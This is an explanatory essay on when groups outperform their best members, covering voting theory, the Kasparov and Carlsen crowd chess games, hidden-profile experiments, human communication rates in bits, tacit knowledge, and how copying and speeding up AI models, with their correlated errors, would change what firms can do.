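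Equal votes can also waste an expert's knowledge. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins ten people who are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority of the 11 is right 81% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the expert alone. The best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right, which makes the expert's vote worth about 5.4 of the others. With these weights, the group is right 90.6% of the time. The ten extra people therefore improve on the expert by just over half a percentage point, and only because the group knows exactly how accurate each member is.

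The theorem's most demanding assumption is independence. If all the voters have read the same misleading report, they will make the same mistake, and adding voters who have read it too won't help. Averaging numerical estimates has the same strength and weakness. AI Impacts describes a 1924 experiment by Gordon in which people estimated weights. Group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging helps because random errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

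### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began an online game against the World Team, which anybody could join by voting. After each of Kasparov's moves, the team had 24 hours to vote on a reply, and it played the move with the most votes. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters.

Anatoly Karpov, an earlier champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft gave the World Team four coaches aged 14 to 19, who each recommended a move. The Independent's *Games* reported Kasparov's explanation that none of the four was famous enough for the public to follow them for their name alone.

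The public followed one of the coaches anyway: Irina Krush, who was 15 and already the American women's champion. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that attacked two of Kasparov's pawns and that nobody had played in a recorded game. *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* credits the discovery to her alone. She got another coach to recommend it too, and it won 53% of the vote. From then on she kept a tree of analysis and added the suggestions and refutations that people posted on the game's bulletin board. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On move 18 they chose it by 43% to 35%, although the other three coaches all preferred a different move.

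Marko and Haworth (1999) estimated in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, and that 10 to 20 people formed the core of regular analysts. Condorcet's theorem hardly applies, because thousands of votes expressed a handful of opinions. Krush helped to find good moves and collected the detailed arguments that convinced others they were good. The recognition limit makes both jobs necessary.

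Later computer analysis showed that after 50 moves each, the World could still have drawn the game with perfect play. It lost the draw on move 54 by giving up a pawn, as Krush and the bulletin board had recommended. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have kept the draw. The position was so difficult that even Kasparov, analysing it straight after the game, did not find the winning route. On move 58 an email mix-up delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters picked a weaker move that lost quickly. The World resigned after 62 moves and four months.

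The vote wasn't secure either. Marko and Haworth describe a demonstration in which one team member, acting alone, supplied 5% of the vote for a deliberately bad move.

Kasparov's win over a team of 58,000 is weak evidence that a crowd cannot match one genius, because it was a single game and both sides had help. The World used chess programs and the analysis of a group of Russian grandmasters, while Kasparov sometimes consulted two assistants and read the World's public discussion of its plans. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. The result also doesn't show whether the World outperformed its own best member, because Kasparov was on the other side. The team probably played better than Krush would have alone, but nobody can tell whether it played better than the strongest grandmaster who advised it would have.

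A more recent crowd did slightly better. Michigan Public (2025) reported that about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a game lasting six and a half weeks. They played a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on move five, 35% of the crowd voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it failed by only 700 votes. The crowd had five coaches, one of whom said that its discussions became more organised as the game went on. This result is also hard to interpret, because chess programs were by then far stronger than any person and nobody can know whether players used them at home.

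### Experiments that compare groups with their best members

Showing that a group beats an individual is easier than showing that it beats its best member. Suppose one person in five can solve a puzzle. A group of four has a 59% chance of containing at least one such person, so it will solve the puzzle about three times as often as an individual, even if the other members contribute nothing.

Most of the older studies in the AI Impacts review do not rule out this explanation. Shaw (1932) gave spatial, logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups did much better, mainly because they succeeded more often. Gurnee (1936) found that groups got through mazes faster and with fewer false moves. Thorndike (1938) found that groups did better at completing vocabulary items and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. A crossword solver can check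 a suggestion against the letters already in the grid, while somebody making a crossword has more freedom and fewer checks.

Working together did help Shaw's groups catch mistakes. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually spotted the mistake. This agrees with the later finding that groups are better at rejecting wrong answers than at recognising right ones.

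The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues ran a fairer test in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Each of ten letters stood for a different digit, so there were 3,628,800 possible codes. On each turn, participants proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters, then guessed at the code and learned whether they were right. For instance, if A + B came to CD, they could work out that C was 1, because two different digits add to at most 17.

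Laughlin's team compared groups of three, four and five with the best of an equal number of people working separately. People were assigned at random, so the best of three separate people is a good estimate of how the best member of a three-person group would have done alone. The groups needed fewer turns than the best individuals and proposed more complex sums. Choosing the best of several separate attempts cannot produce this result, so the members must have gained something from working together.

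However, groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. The puzzle also suits groups unusually well. Once somebody points out that C must be 1, everyone can see that it is true, so the group rarely has to take an expert's word for anything.

For estimates and perceptual judgements, the gains depend partly on whether members know how reliable their own judgements are. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* reports that pairs who tell each other how confident they are do better than individuals at judging which of two briefly shown patterns has more contrast. But the average of several estimates by one person can also beat that person's best single estimate, so some of the apparent benefit of working together may come from having more than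 one estimate.

Psychologists have usually explained good group estimates by saying that groups give more weight to their more competent members. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, proposed instead that individual members become more accurate during the discussion. If so, a group can make its best member more accurate as well as identify them. Neither the best-of-many model nor Condorcet's theorem allows for this improvement.

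Groups may also do better when their members have worked together before. AI Impacts describes a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which such groups were better at detecting lies than newly formed ones. Earlier research had found that new groups were no better at it than individuals.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted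 for a little over 40% of the variation.

This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or that of its smartest member. Groups scored higher if their members were better at reading other people's emotions and shared speaking turns more equally. If that is right, hiring cleverer people is not the only way to get a cleverer group, and may not be the best.

Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined the evidence and doubted that the factor exists. They argued that it explained little of the variation on most of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups that hardly tried would score badly on everything, which would make results on different tasks correlate even if groups had no general ability.

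Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They found support for a general factor and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. They had much more data than Woolley had in 2010, but she was one of the co-authors, so the study isn't an independent confirmation.

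The dispute has limited bearing on this question because a general factor would rank groups against other groups, not against their own members. The top-ranked group could still do worse than its best member on a task that depends on a single insight.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, problem solvers looked for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each solver had a fixed search method. One might look 1, 5 and 7 places ahead, while another looked 2, 3 and 11 places ahead. A solver moved whenever it found a higher number and stopped when its method found no improvement. In a group, the next solver took over from that point.

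Hong and Page compared a group of the ten best problem solvers with a group of ten chosen at random. The random group did slightly better on average. The best solvers tended to use similar methods, so they got stuck in the same places, whereas someone in the random group could usually make further progress.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group drawn from a very large pool of solvers will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the pool's best solvers. The conditions include that every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, and that wherever one gets stuck, another solver in the pool can make progress.

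The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. In a sufficiently large pool, the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The random group is large enough to include everyone needed to reach the best answer from any starting point, so the assumptions all but guarantee that it wins. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness in a search, not of diversity.

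Thompson seems right that the theorem proves little, but the mechanism in the simulation is real. Ten people who get stuck in the same place are no more use than one, and a less able colleague with a different method may help them get past it. The simulation does leave out the recognition limit, since any solver can tell which of two numbers is higher.

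## How much does slow communication between people cost?

When the members of a group know different things, the group benefits only if they share what they know. People do this by speaking and writing, which are far slower than the signalling inside a brain or between computers. Researchers compare the speeds of these channels in bits per second.

### How fast people speak, in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. A predictable answer carries less. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, learning which one occurred supplies, on average,

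H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits. A fair coin supplies one bit per toss, but a coin that lands heads 90% of the time supplies only 0.47, because anyone could usually guess the result.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured speech this way in 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019). Ten native speakers of each language read aloud 15 short texts, which had roughly the same meaning in every language. The researchers counted syllables per second, ignoring pauses of more than 150 milliseconds. They used separate collections of written text to estimate how hard a syllable is to predict from the one before it. These estimates ranged from about 5 bits per syllable in Basque to 8 in Vietnamese. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research agency CNRS, 5 bits corresponds to guessing among 32 possible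 syllables and 8 bits to guessing among 256.

Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gave an average of about 39 bits a second. People tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. Reaching 39 bits a second takes 7.8 syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable, but only 4.9 at 8 bits. The match between languages is only approximate, since the standard deviation was about 5 bits a second.

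The figure of 39 bits a second is probably higher than what a listener learns, because listeners also use grammar and the topic to predict what comes next, and real conversation has pauses. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate about 13 bits a second for an English presentation by multiplying 160 words a minute by five characters a word and one bit a character. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on animal communication, cites a separate estimate by Bergey and DeDeo, also about 13 bits a second, for the information in words as opposed to sounds. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that people speak more slowly in a second language and put less information into each syllable they pronounce, which must slow down many multinational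 teams.

### Do people think at ten bits a second?

Zheng and Meister argue that nearly everything people do deliberately runs at about 10 bits a second. A good typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. If the text is a random string of letters, the typist slows down sharply.

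The one-bit figure is a little low for human readers. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people guessed the next character of English texts more than 100,000 times. The results implied about 1.4 bits per character, which would raise the typist's rate to 14 bits a second.

Other tasks give similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion who solved one blindfolded had inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 2²²⁶ possibilities, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The full list of tasks runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising drawings of objects, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Meister pointed out in The Transmitter's interview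 *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that people take information in at about the same rate as they put it out, so slow fingers don't explain the limit.

The figure for the senses comes from the eye. A cone, one of the cells that detect light in daytime, produces a voltage with a range about 100 times as large as its random noise, and this voltage can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives

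20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits a second

The human eye has about six million cones, which together carry 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, which is 100 million times the information rate of human behaviour, and call the ratio one of the largest unexplained numbers in brain science.

Some of that ratio comes from comparing different quantities. A billion bits a second is the most the cones could transmit under ideal conditions, including every flicker of light, whereas the figure of 10 includes only choices that matter to a task. If Zheng and Meister had counted the force and exact timing of every keystroke, the typist's rate would have been much higher. They left these out because the typist doesn't intend them and the reader doesn't need them. But this difference in counting doesn't explain the whole gap, because people can't follow two conversations at once,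 even though their ears pick up both.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a critique, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Meister replied to objections about unconscious processing that faster processing is possible in principle but that he knew of no proven case (Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*). Catching one's balance on ice may be such a case, but to measure it in comparable bits, researchers would have to decide which of many small muscle movements count as separate choices.

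This dispute matters little for communication, because people can't tell colleagues about signals they aren't aware of. Whether conscious thought runs faster than speech matters more. If it does, a direct connection to the brain might let people share ideas much faster, which is one of Elon Musk's reasons for developing brain implants at Neuralink. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, because all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies and don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans.

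If Zheng and Meister are right, faster speech would do little for an organisation, because listeners couldn't keep up. Each person would still have to divide the few bits a second they can process between listening to colleagues and doing their own work.

### A week of talk and a fraction of a second of vision

Somebody who talked for 40 hours without a break, at 39 bits a second, would transmit about 5.6 million bits (144,000 seconds × 39), or 0.7 megabytes. This is about the size of one or two photographs.

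Signalling is far faster inside one brain than between people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an estimate by Koch and colleagues that the human optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, carries about 10 million bits a second. Koch's team recorded from nerve cells in guinea pigs and scaled the result up to the roughly one million fibres of the human nerve. Zheng and Meister put the nerve's capacity at up to 100 million bits a second, assuming 50 electrical pulses a second per fibre and 2 bits per pulse.

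A better comparison for two colleagues is the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *Fiber composition of the human corpus callosum* (Aboitiz et al., 1992) estimates that it has about 200 million fibres. Zheng and Meister roughly estimate that a single neuron in the cortex carries 10 bits a second, so the fibres together might carry 2 billion bits a second.

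| Channel | Bits a second | Time to carry 5.6 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 40 hours |
| Dial-up line | 56,000 | 100 seconds |
| Optic nerve, scaled up from guinea pigs | 10 million | 0.6 seconds |
| Optic nerve, upper limit | 100 million | 0.06 seconds |
| Corpus callosum, rough upper limit | 2 billion | 0.003 seconds |

The last figure is certainly too high, because many fibres probably carry overlapping signals. But even if 99.9% of those bits were redundant, the remaining 2 million bits a second would be about 50,000 times the rate of speech.

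It doesn't follow that two people with a connection like this would think 50,000 times better together. One person already has all this wiring and still types at 10 bits a second. The connection inside the head lets the two halves work on the same thing without either having to describe it, whereas colleagues have to put what they are thinking into words and then work out what the other person meant. (AI models may be able to skip this step by exchanging their internal states directly.)

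### Why a few bits can be enough

People communicate more than a count of bits suggests. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague, "It's the same fault as in March." The sentence has 31 characters, so at about one bit per character it carries about 31 bits, and it takes less than three seconds to say. If the colleague worked on the fault in March, she now knows which valve has failed, how to confirm it and whom to call. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that the speaker and listener share. The number can be short because the listener already knows the content it refers to.

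A new employee would learn almost nothing from the same sentence. People need time to build their shared codebook. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, pairs of people repeatedly had to refer to the same abstract shapes. One description started as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and shrank to "the ice skater". The shorter description saves the pair time, but an outsider might not know which shape they mean.

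People also overestimate how much of the codebook they share. Xie and Alanwar report that, among a hundred people, a common noun such as "penguin" has between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, and that each person assumes everyone else uses theirs. Such differences could matter a great deal when a sales department and an engineering department both say that a product is "ready".

Writing overcomes the slowness of speech when one person needs to reach many. A manager can spend an hour on a memo and send it to 10,000 employees, who can read it whenever it suits them. They read at about 238 words a minute, which is faster than she could talk. But if each employee replies with a comment that takes one minute to read, the manager needs 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them all. Organisations can therefore spread one person's knowledge to many people far more easily than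 they can gather many people's knowledge in one person's mind.

Waiting for a reply can take longer than exchanging the information. Suppose an aircraft's wing and landing gear need 20 rounds of adjustment to fit each other, and each round takes an hour of calculation. One person working on both parts would finish in 20 hours. Two teams who get each other's answers the next morning would take 20 working days, even if their messages contained only a few numbers.

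### Groups discuss what everybody already knows

People often fail to pass on useful facts even when they have plenty of time. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, the researchers gave each member only part of it, divided so that the best candidate looked worse to everybody than he was. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile.

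Suppose candidate A has eight good points and four bad ones, and candidate B has four of each, so A is the better choice. Each member reads all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Each also reads all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. Everyone therefore sees two good points and four bad ones for A, and four good points and one bad one for B. They can find out that A is better only by combining what they have read.

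Stasser and Titus found that 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was scattered among members. Roughly a quarter of the members had preferred that candidate before the discussion, so talking didn't help.

Part of the explanation is chance. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time. The imbalance is worse in larger groups. With 12 people, a fact they all know comes up 99% of the time, but a fact only one of them knows still comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus also argued that people mostly bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer.

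Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. They mentioned more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew, by two standard deviations. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or through computers.

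These experiments exaggerate the problem for ordinary decisions, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading. They also don't show that speech is too slow, since anyone could read out eight good points of ten words each in half a minute. The difficulty was that the members didn't know their own facts were the ones that mattered.

In a large organisation, the slowness of speech makes this worse. If 10,000 employees each know 100 useful facts that no one else does, reading out all million facts, at ten words each, would take more than 1,000 hours. Nobody has time to listen to that, so employees have to choose what to report and managers have to choose what to pass up, and information is lost at each level, as it is in any hierarchy. Each person chooses without knowing what the others know, which is the same difficulty that made groups of four fail.

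### Skills that people can't put into words

Experts can't describe everything they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the knowledge they can't put into words tacit. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and a good doctor may suspect that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why.

According to Jiang, explanation alone can't teach bodily skills. People learn to ride a bicycle by repeatedly making errors, feeling them and correcting them, until their brain, muscles and senses work together. Even copying one pianist's brain activity into another's brain would not transfer the skill, because the skill would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and earlier practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could transfer purely factual knowledge.

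Intellectual work depends on tacit knowledge too. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new type of laser. He found no scientist who had succeeded using only written sources, even though scientists who knew how to make the laser work had written them. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Suppose an expert worked for ten years, or 20,000 hours, and took in 10 bits of useful information every second, for a total of 720 million bits. Reciting them all at 13 bits a second would take her about 15,400 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Nobody would want to hear most of it, and a good teacher can pass on the main points in far less time. But the expert may not know which of her experiences shaped her judgement, so students have to get much of that experience for themselves.

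Every time an organisation trains someone, it loses time to slow communication. An American surgeon spends four years at medical school and at least five more in hospital training. Training 1,000 surgeons takes at least 9,000 years of students' time, because the thousandth takes as long as the first. When a surgeon retires, the hospital loses any skills she hasn't taught someone else.

### The burden of knowledge

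If people learn slowly and each generation starts from nothing, the growth of knowledge becomes a problem. The economist Benjamin Jones analysed this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must study for longer or learn a smaller part of their field.

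Longer study and narrower specialisation both have drawbacks. Somebody who starts research at 25 and retires at 65 works for 40 years, and five more years of study would remove an eighth of that time. If she instead learns half as much of the field, a problem that one person could have solved may need two people, who have to coordinate and who each understand only part of it.

Jones tested the idea with data on American inventors and their patents. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. The data also supported a less obvious prediction of his model, that people in fields with more to learn would specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, but would not study for longer.

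Other causes could produce some of these trends. Universities may require more qualifications than the work needs, and email and cheaper travel make it easier to form teams. Knowledge also gets easier to learn as people organise it better. Secondary-school pupils now learn calculus, which only a handful of mathematicians understood in 1690, without repeating Newton's false starts. But if better teaching had fully kept up with the growth of knowledge, we would not expect inventors to both start later and specialise more, so Jones's explanation is probably at least partly right.

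## What would copying the best worker and running it faster add?

A firm can copy an AI model and all its skills by copying its weights, which a hospital can't do with its best surgeon. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill a one-terabyte file, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer in 80 seconds. A machine that has loaded the file can run many copies at once, and each extra copy needs only enough memory for its own context window.

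### A firm that can duplicate its staff

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel developed the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes that AI systems can do almost anything a person can, and describes a company where they hold every job. In this scenario, Google could run a million copies of an AI equivalent of Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers. The copies would have tacit knowledge too, since copying weights doesn't require anyone to explain what is in them. The company's supply of top talent would then depend on how much computing power it could buy.

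Copying also changes how much training is worth paying for. A surgeon has only one career in which to recoup the cost of five extra years of study. If, to use invented figures, extra training for a model cost £100 million and 100,000 copies used it, the cost would be £1,000 per copy. Patel therefore expects firms to give their AI workers the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. That would ease the burden of knowledge, because one worker could master several fields and its successors wouldn't have to start from nothing.

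Firms could also copy whole AI teams. People who have worked together for years know who is good at what and understand each other's shorthand, and a rival can't recreate this by hiring equally able strangers. An AI team would keep this kind of shared knowledge in its members' weights, instructions, notes and context windows. These are all data, so a firm could save a team that worked well and start copies of it on a thousand projects. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied.

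Patel thinks copying would change management even more than other work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on some 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing them with copies of an AI chief executive that would plan every product and review every change to the code. The chief executive's instructions would lose less of their intended meaning on the way down, because each manager would interpret them much as the chief executive did. But the managers would also share the chief executive's misjudgements, so none of them would be likely to notice a mistake they all made.

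Patel called the essay casual speculation and said he was 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would work. AI companies already routinely run many copies of one model. It is much less certain that a firm could find a million separate jobs for a million excellent engineers, or that their combined judgement would be much better than one engineer's.

### Sotala's earlier estimate

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, had already described copying as an advantage of any mind that runs on a computer, including "uploads", hypothetical human minds transferred to a machine. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, and American parents spend more than $200,000 on the first 18 years. A copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on, so the amount of hardware limits how many copies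 can exist.

Sotala also considered a digital mind that ran on hacked computers, and estimated that it could run 12,000 copies. The largest network of hijacked computers he cited had 350,000 machines. A volunteer computing project of the time averaged about 3.4 billion operations a second per machine, and Sotala assumed that future machines would be a hundred times faster. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and dividing by the 10¹³ he assumed one mind would need gives 12,000.

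The result depends almost entirely on that last number. Sotala cites estimates of up to 10¹⁴ operations a second for an artificial mind, and the highest would allow only 1,200 copies. The estimates cited for an upload are at least 10¹⁸, and the whole network could not run even one upload at normal speed.

Demand might also limit the number of copies. Sotala reports an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that owners would keep making copies until the wage for one more only covered the cost of its hardware. A firm that ran out of useful work for its copies would stop well short of the maximum.

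### How many copies could one cluster run?

Today's models allow a more direct estimate, because the computers that trained a model can also run it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer multiplies almost every weight by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. During training, it also calculates how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with about two for running the model.

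Suppose a cluster trains a model with W weights on D tokens in T seconds. It performs 6WD/T operations a second. If the same cluster then runs the model at two operations per weight per token, it can generate

(6WD/T) / 2W = 3D/T

tokens a second. The number of weights cancels out, so the estimate doesn't depend on the size of the model. With 15 trillion tokens and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough for some 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

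A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so each copy would write about 2,250 words a minute, nearly 20 times as fast as a good typist. The copies could also work all 168 hours of the week, so 100,000 of them would put in as many hours as 420,000 people working 40-hour weeks. But much of the text would be intermediate reasoning that nobody else needs to read, so word counts exaggerate how much useful work a copy does.

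The estimate also leaves out several factors that would reduce the number of copies. During training, chips can process many tokens of a text at once, but a copy has to write its tokens one at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently. If the chips worked at a quarter of their training efficiency, the cluster could run only about 26,000 copies. Agents also read documents, messages and the output of their tools. Reading a token for the first time takes about as many operations as writing one, so an agent that reads nine new tokens for each one it writes would need ten times as much computing power. Together, these corrections leave about 2,600 copies. Long context windows would reduce the number further, because each copy needs memory for all the text in its context.

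Other omissions make the estimate too low. Copies use little computing power while they wait for a tool to respond. A company may own several clusters, and it may give simple jobs to a smaller model. The same cluster could run about ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth as many weights. A range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand copies seems more reasonable than any single figure.

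The speed of 50 tokens a second is also an assumption. If each copy ran at 500, the formula would give about 10,000 copies with the same total output. On real hardware, total output changes with the speed of each copy.

### Why more speed differs from more copies

Extra copies, like extra clerks, cannot shorten a serial task such as the 83-hour satellite calculation. A single copy working ten times as fast as the clerk would finish it in a little over eight hours.

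Most projects are partly serial. Amdahl's law, which Sotala takes from computer science, says that if a fraction f of the work can be split among n workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a project can be split among copies of a worker, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred copies 9.2 times as fast, and 100,000 copies almost ten times as fast. More copies can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the tenth of the work that can't be split still takes as long as before. A single copy running a hundred times faster would finish the whole project in a hundredth of the time, if it never had to wait for anything else.

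Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size. Sotala cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that most of the extra work can be split between processors. A firm with 100,000 copies might not design one engine much sooner, but it could compare thousands of designs.

Small differences in speed add up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year.

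He also discusses a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose AI systems need two years to design computers twice as fast as the ones they run on. If they then move to the new computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. But factories still have to build each generation of computers, and they would not speed up just because the designers did.

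Making a model faster is also harder than running more copies of it. To generate a token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory. Once it has read them, it can calculate the next token for many copies in little more time than for one. If the reading takes a hundredth of a second, no copy can write more than 100 tokens a second, but dozens of copies can each write at that speed. Engineers can spread the weights over more chips so that each chip has less to read, but the chips then have to exchange results for every token, and that coordination takes time.

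In 2012 Sotala noted that computers were already improving mainly by doing more things in parallel. He suggested that a digital mind could use parallel processing to give itself a larger working memory, which would let it weigh more considerations at once even if it couldn't think any faster.

### What is a million copies' judgement worth?

Many copies can still be valuable on a question that nobody can split into parts, if the firm combines their answers. Condorcet's theorem shows that this works well when their errors are independent. But copies of one model start with the same blind spots, so they will make many of the same errors.

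Effective team size measures how much this matters. It is the number of fully independent members who would supply as much evidence as the actual, partly redundant team. Suppose N judges each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. To find the variance of their average, we add up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by N². The result is

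σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of M independent judges has a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Judges | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
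|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.5, a million copies provide as much evidence as two independent judges. If each copy has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a normal approximation suggests that the majority of a million copies would be right about 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and about 98% of the time at 0.01. The approximation is rough at 0.5, where the copies are equivalent to so few independent judges. Making the copies less alike would therefore help far more than adding copies.

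The formula applies to judgement on a single question and doesn't limit divided labour. If 12,000 copies each check one of 12,000 invoices, they finish in the time it takes to check one invoice, however similar the copies are. Correlation matters if a second copy checks the work of the first. Suppose every invoice contains a mistake and each checker misses 10% of the mistakes. Two independent checkers would both miss 1%, or 120 invoices. Two copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 5.5%, or 660.

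### Thirty copies of one model

The correlation between copies seems to be high in practice. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents on 724 hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic, 1,017 arithmetic word problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the team's final answer was the most common one.

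The agents revised their answers under three conditions. In a debate, they read other agents' answers and reasoning. In self-correction, each agent reread only its own answer. In the placebo condition, they read answers to unrelated questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how varied a team's answers were by calculating 2ᴴ, where H is the information, in bits, gained by learning which answer an agent gave. This is 1 if all 30 agents agree, 2 if they split equally between two answers, and 30 if each gives a different answer.

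The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion weights. On the arithmetic problems, 30 debating agents had an effective team size of 1.8, compared with 6.1 for self-correction and 6.4 for the placebo. On the multiple-choice and science questions, the effective size of debating teams was between 1.1 and 1.2.

Agents did learn from one another. In teams of ten working on arithmetic, about 9% of agents moved from a wrong answer to the right one during a debate, and only 0.5% moved the other way. But they also tended to adopt whichever answer was most common. On the science questions, 30 debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the placebo.

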